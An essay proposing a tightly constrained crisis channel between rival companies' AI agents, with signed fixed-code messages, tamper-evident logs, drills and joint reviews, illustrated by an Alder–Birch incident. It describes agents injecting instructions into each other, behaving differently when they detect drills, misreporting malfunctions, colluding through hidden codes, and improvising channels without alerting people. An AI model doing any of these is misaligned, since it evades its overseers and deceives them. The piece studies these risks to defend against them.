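Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their proposal, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, would set rules of conduct for autonomous ships and aircraft and have militaries tell each other about deployments in disputed areas. It could also include a hotline for incidents in progress.

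Their other model was prize law, the old rules on how warships and privateers could treat ships they met in wartime. Captains at sea had to act without instructions, as an autonomous drone may. Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. Prize law failed this test in the First World War because submarines had to surface to obey it, which exposed them to attack.

The idea has attracted little work since. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at the project's workshop believed that people had spent more hours that day on such measures for autonomous systems than in all the time before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after the American and Chinese presidents' November 2024 statement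 on human control of nuclear weapons, still presents the agreement as a possibility.

Tom Shugart came closer to proposing messages between machines in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). He recommended standard signals for uncrewed craft, radio frequencies for communicating with crewed ships and aircraft, and a way to show that an operator had lost control of a craft. A drone that broadcast this loss of control would be sending a crisis message about itself.

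Research on commercial agents covers more of what a channel would need. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list tools for linking an agent to a legal person, carrying messages between agents, enforcing their commitments and undoing their actions. They also suggest that agents could file incident reports or warn other agents about a security weakness. These are most of the components of a crisis channel, although the paper proposes them for general use.

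Companies need shared tools more as their agents start to interact with each other. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures that no single organisation's controls can address. They distinguish shared environments, where organisations have agreed on rules, from the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A crisis channel would be much easier to set up in a shared environment, because the companies could agree on its rules before their agents interacted.

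The closest thing under discussion in industry is a reporting scheme for people, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed in August 2026. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the European Union's deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents run from two to fifteen days. Such reports can help prevent the next incident, but they would come too late to stop two agents from turning a misunderstanding into a clash, which could happen within a minute.

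### Who is speaking, and for whom

An agent that receives an emergency message first has to know who sent it. Registries of AI agents do not yet settle this. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on a blockchain, has had working registries since January 2026, but they certify that a record exists "rather than that it means anything" (*Web3 x AI Agents*, 2025). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most of the registered identities were placeholders, and that a single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to fake an agent's reputation.

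Two companies that know each other could exchange digital keys in person without a public registry, as embassies once delivered encryption tapes for the Moscow–Washington hotline. Each agent would then sign its messages with a code that only the holder of its company's secret key could produce. Someone could still steal the key, so each company would need a quick way to cancel it and a separate telephone number for checking suspicious messages.

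A genuine message is of little use if the sender can't do what it promises. The agent on the channel might agree to stop a faulty agent without being able to stop it. *The Law of Stop* points out that if an agent runs at several sites, somebody would have to reach every site, stop the copies in the right order and check that each had stopped. European law can also move the duty to act to a company that has modified the system, even if that company is less able to stop it.

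Each company should write down in advance which promises its channel agent can make, and give it the controls to keep them. The agent might have the authority to shut down the company's other agents and cancel their passwords, but not to accept legal liability or promise anything about next month. It should also be separate from the agents it speaks for, because a malfunctioning agent can't be relied on to report its own malfunction accurately or to stop when it says it will.

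### What the messages can contain

Language models can mistake text they read for instructions. If rivals' agents wrote to each other freely, one could manipulate the other through the channel. Chan and colleagues note that weaker agents may be more vulnerable to this when they deal with stronger ones, and that malicious text could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.

A short list of fixed messages would remove most of this danger. Each message would consist of a code and a few fields for times, addresses and case numbers, and ordinary software would reject anything else before it reached a language model. Because a fixed list can't cover unforeseen events, one code should mean "a person needs to call you". The companies would also have to define the codes carefully, since Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that others trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous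 as an ambiguous one.

Every claim sent over the channel should come with something the receiver can check. Shugart distinguishes facts about uncrewed craft that a rival can verify from those it can't. A rival can observe a drone's position, speed and markings, but can't readily tell whether a person is flying it, who owns it or what it would do if attacked. Similarly, Birch, a company whose network an outside agent has entered, can check which addresses the agent used and whether it has stopped, but not why it entered.

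Logs can supply some of the missing evidence if agents can't falsify them. A company could record an agent's actions in a system the agent can't alter, and send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each entry as it is made. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the entry, so an entry edited later would no longer match it. Fingerprints wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start. Under SAFE's draft, members are asked to preserve similar evidence, including the agent's prompts, permissions and use of tools.

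Outside inspectors could certify facts that a log can't show, such as which controls a company has over its agents, but their certificates are only as reliable as the inspectors themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a firm, TRUSTe, that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. Websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from one.

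### When no answer comes

An unanswered message may mean the other side is attacking, its equipment has failed, or someone is blocking the line. The agents therefore need a deadline for replies and a default action that is safe in all three cases. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous weapons could follow a "shoot-second" rule, firing only if fired upon. A defensive agent on a network could block the intruder's addresses, save its records and call a duty engineer. If silence triggered retaliation, an outsider could start a fight between two companies by jamming their channel.

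The default is safer if the agent lacks the means to do anything drastic. Shugart points out that agreements limiting weapons on the India-China border did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but may have kept deaths down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs. Companies could similarly restrict a defensive agent to actions they can undo. Chan and colleagues propose carrying agents' traffic separately from people's, which would also help, because a company could then cut off a rival's agents without cutting off the rival's customers.

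### Records, drills and reviews

People need to be able to read the channel's messages to supervise it, so software should translate every message into plain language and copy it to engineers at both companies. It should also store a copy where neither company's agents can change it. An engineer who receives hundreds of alerts a day will soon ignore them, as Chan and colleagues warn about oversight systems in general. The software could therefore phone engineers only about real incidents and leave routine messages for weekly spot checks.

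Daily tests would catch expired keys and broken connections, but unannounced drills would be needed to show how an agent behaves under pressure, especially after its developer has retrained it. Some agents may act differently if they recognise a drill, so they should get no sign that they are in one, and engineers should intercept any harmful action before it takes effect. An agent that expects drills might also mistake a real emergency for one. SAFE's draft partly addresses this problem, since it would require a member to report an incident even if its agent had believed that the environment was simulated.

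Finally, people from both companies need to meet regularly and compare records, as the navies did. They would decide whether anyone had misused the channel and clear senders whose false messages were honest mistakes. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a similar review that focuses on learning, not blame. But Axios notes that SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose, so the two companies should agree beforehand on what each may do with the other's records.

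### The price of a new name

A state caught lying on a crisis channel can't come back the next month as a different state, but an AI agent might. This weakens the threat that kept the sender honest in the earlier model. If the agent can return under a new name at a cost of c, detection costs it no more than c. With g again the gain from a lie and q the chance of detection, honesty pays only when, roughly,

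g ≤ qc.

If we keep the original numbers, including q = 0.5, and set c = 1, the limit falls from 9 to 0.5. A lie worth 5 now has an expected net gain of 4.5, and the agent can repeat it under its next name.

An agent that takes a new name has to spend more than the registration fee. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat its customers, drop its identity and start again. The model includes the time and money the agent needs to win back business, which can be considerable even if a new identity is nearly free. But a good reputation also attracts more business, and so increases what the agent can take by cheating.

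One way to increase what a liar loses when caught is to treat newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) found that much cooperation can survive even when new names are easy to get, if newcomers have to "pay their dues" first. Suppose others ignore an agent for its first seven periods on the channel. A liar who is caught and returns under a new name then loses the value of those periods, about 9.4, plus the fee of 1, for a total of 10.4. The limit rises to 5.2, just enough to deter the lie worth 5. On a crisis channel, though, ignoring newcomers could be dangerous, because a newcomer's first message might be an honest warning.

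The companies could instead require a deposit, which a sender would lose if a review found it had lied. With c = 1, a deposit of 9 would be just enough to deter the same lie. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make the channel more expensive for honest senders. If reviewers wrongly took the deposit after 5 percent of honest messages, an honest sender would lose 0.45 per period on average, more than a fifth of what the channel is worth to it.

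Among companies that know each other, it is probably best to penalize the company rather than its agent. The company then can't escape the penalty by renaming the agent, and c becomes the cost of starting a new company and winning its customers, which will usually exceed the value of the channel. The penalty also gives the company a reason to train and supervise its agent carefully, whereas a malfunctioning agent may not weigh consequences at all.

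### Copies, retraining and speed

A company can run a thousand copies of one agent, all vouching for each other. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that no current standard guarantees that two AI agents are distinct. Receivers looking for independent confirmation should therefore count companies rather than agents. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for payments between agents, similarly limits the total trust that honest agents extend to a group, so that the group gains nothing by creating more identities.

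A rival that obtains a copy of the receiving agent can privately test thousands of messages on it and send only the one that works, which it could not do with a human diplomat. The fixed message list limits this tactic, as does keeping important decisions out of the language model.

An agent's record also becomes less informative when its company retrains or replaces the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifying agents partly by fingerprints of their algorithm and behaviour, which might reveal a replacement. A simpler rule would require companies to announce every model change and repeat the drills before the new version uses the channel.

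Lack of time may be the hardest problem to fix. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), governments managed past crises partly because they had hours rather than seconds to decide. Engineers can't join an exchange that lasts less than a minute, so they have to make most of their decisions when they write the rules, as the designers of TCAS did.

In other respects, software is easier to check than a government. A company could let inspectors confirm that the program running on the channel is the one both sides approved. It could also let them rerun a faulty agent from its saved starting point to see whether it makes the same mistake, which is impossible with a government's decision. Neither check would prove good intentions, since inspectors can't predict everything a language model will do by examining it, and a company could keep a second, hidden agent. But the checks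 could make some claims of an accident much more credible than they would be from a state.

### One incident, four messages

Suppose two rival companies, Alder and Birch, run data centres and share many customers. Alder uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its own servers. One night, a mistake in a list of addresses sends the agent to Birch's network. Birch's defensive agent blocks it, but Alder's agent treats the block as a technical fault and tries again from other addresses. To Birch, this looks like an intruder evading its defences.

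Birch's defensive agent prepares to block all traffic from Alder, which would stop the probing but also interrupt service for their shared customers. The agent's rules require it to use the crisis channel and alert the duty engineer first.

| Time | Message | Attached | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Birch to Alder: "Your network is probing ours. Answer within 60 seconds." | Case number, times and some of the addresses | Alder's channel agent searches its own logs |
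| 15 seconds | Alder to Birch: "The agent is ours. We did not intend this and are stopping it." | The agent's identifier and signed log entries | Birch keeps its blocks in place and waits |
| 40 seconds | Alder to Birch: "We have stopped it." | Time of shutdown, and every address and account the agent used | Birch checks that the probing has ended and locks the accounts |
| 55 seconds | Birch to Alder: "We see no more probing. We will not disconnect you." | Case number and a list of the remaining blocks | Alder checks that its other traffic is getting through |

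Birch's decision depends on whether the probing has stopped, which it can check itself, so it doesn't need to believe that the probing was an accident. The engineers can discuss Alder's explanation in the morning, using both sets of logs.

Waiting for the answer is risky because a real attacker could use the extra minute. Suppose Birch puts the chance of an attack at 0.3, and a minute's delay in responding to one would cost it $10,000. A needless disconnection would cost $200,000, and nine out of ten accidents can be cleared up over the channel within the minute. Waiting then costs $3,000 on average and saves 0.7 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $126,000. With the other figures unchanged, Birch should wait unless a minute's delay during an attack would cost it more than $420,000. A company might therefore allow 60 seconds for its office network and none for a system that controls a power station.

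### The same messages from an attacker

If the probing is an attack, the attacker might send the two replies in Alder's place. If he is an outsider without Alder's key, the replies fail the signature check. Birch's agent then acts as if it had received no reply, keeps its blocks in place and leaves the decision about disconnecting to the engineer.

An attacker who has stolen the key gets past that check. His first reply gains him little, because no message on the channel can lift a block or extend the deadline. If he claims to have stopped while still probing from addresses Birch can see, Birch can tell from its sensors that he is lying. If he does stop, hoping to get in by another route while Birch relaxes, Birch's agent goes on watching all other traffic, because the fourth message closes only the one case. Meanwhile, Alder's engineers see from their copies of the messages that someone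 is having a conversation their agent never had, and they cancel the key.

The copies don't help if Alder itself is the attacker. It can sign the messages properly, stop the visible probing and call it an accident. The remaining safeguard is the joint review. If the log fingerprints show that somebody gave the agent Birch's addresses on purpose, Alder loses its deposit and its place on the channel. That may not deter a company that expects to steal something very valuable. In that case, the design can only limit what Alder gains by lying, which here was less than a minute of extra time and no new access.

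An attacker could also forge the first message to trick Alder into shutting down a healthy agent. A message signed with a key stolen from Birch would pass the signature check, but Alder's agent would find no matching traffic in its logs and would reply that the probing did not come from Alder.

### Could the agents collude?

Rival companies' agents could use a private line meant for safety to coordinate against customers, or in ways their supervisors would forbid if they knew. Reid and colleagues include hidden coordination among the risks of multi-agent systems, along with communication that gradually becomes unreadable to people. Chan and colleagues write that better cooperation between agents can harm everyone outside the group.

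Agents with internet access can already find ways to reach each other, so withholding a channel would not remove this risk. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), agents in this year's incidents improvised channels when official ones were unavailable or forbidden, and none of them alerted a person. A narrow official channel would give agents an approved way to report a problem while adding little to their ability to coordinate, though it would not stop them from improvising others.

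This reply depends on the channel staying narrow. The experiments with number messages suggest that even a time or a case number could carry a hidden meaning, so ordinary software rather than the agent should fill in those fields from the logs. An outside auditor could hold a full set of records, because the two companies might themselves want to collude. Engineers at either company should be able to switch the channel off and use the telephone instead, for example if a message matches no event in either company's logs.
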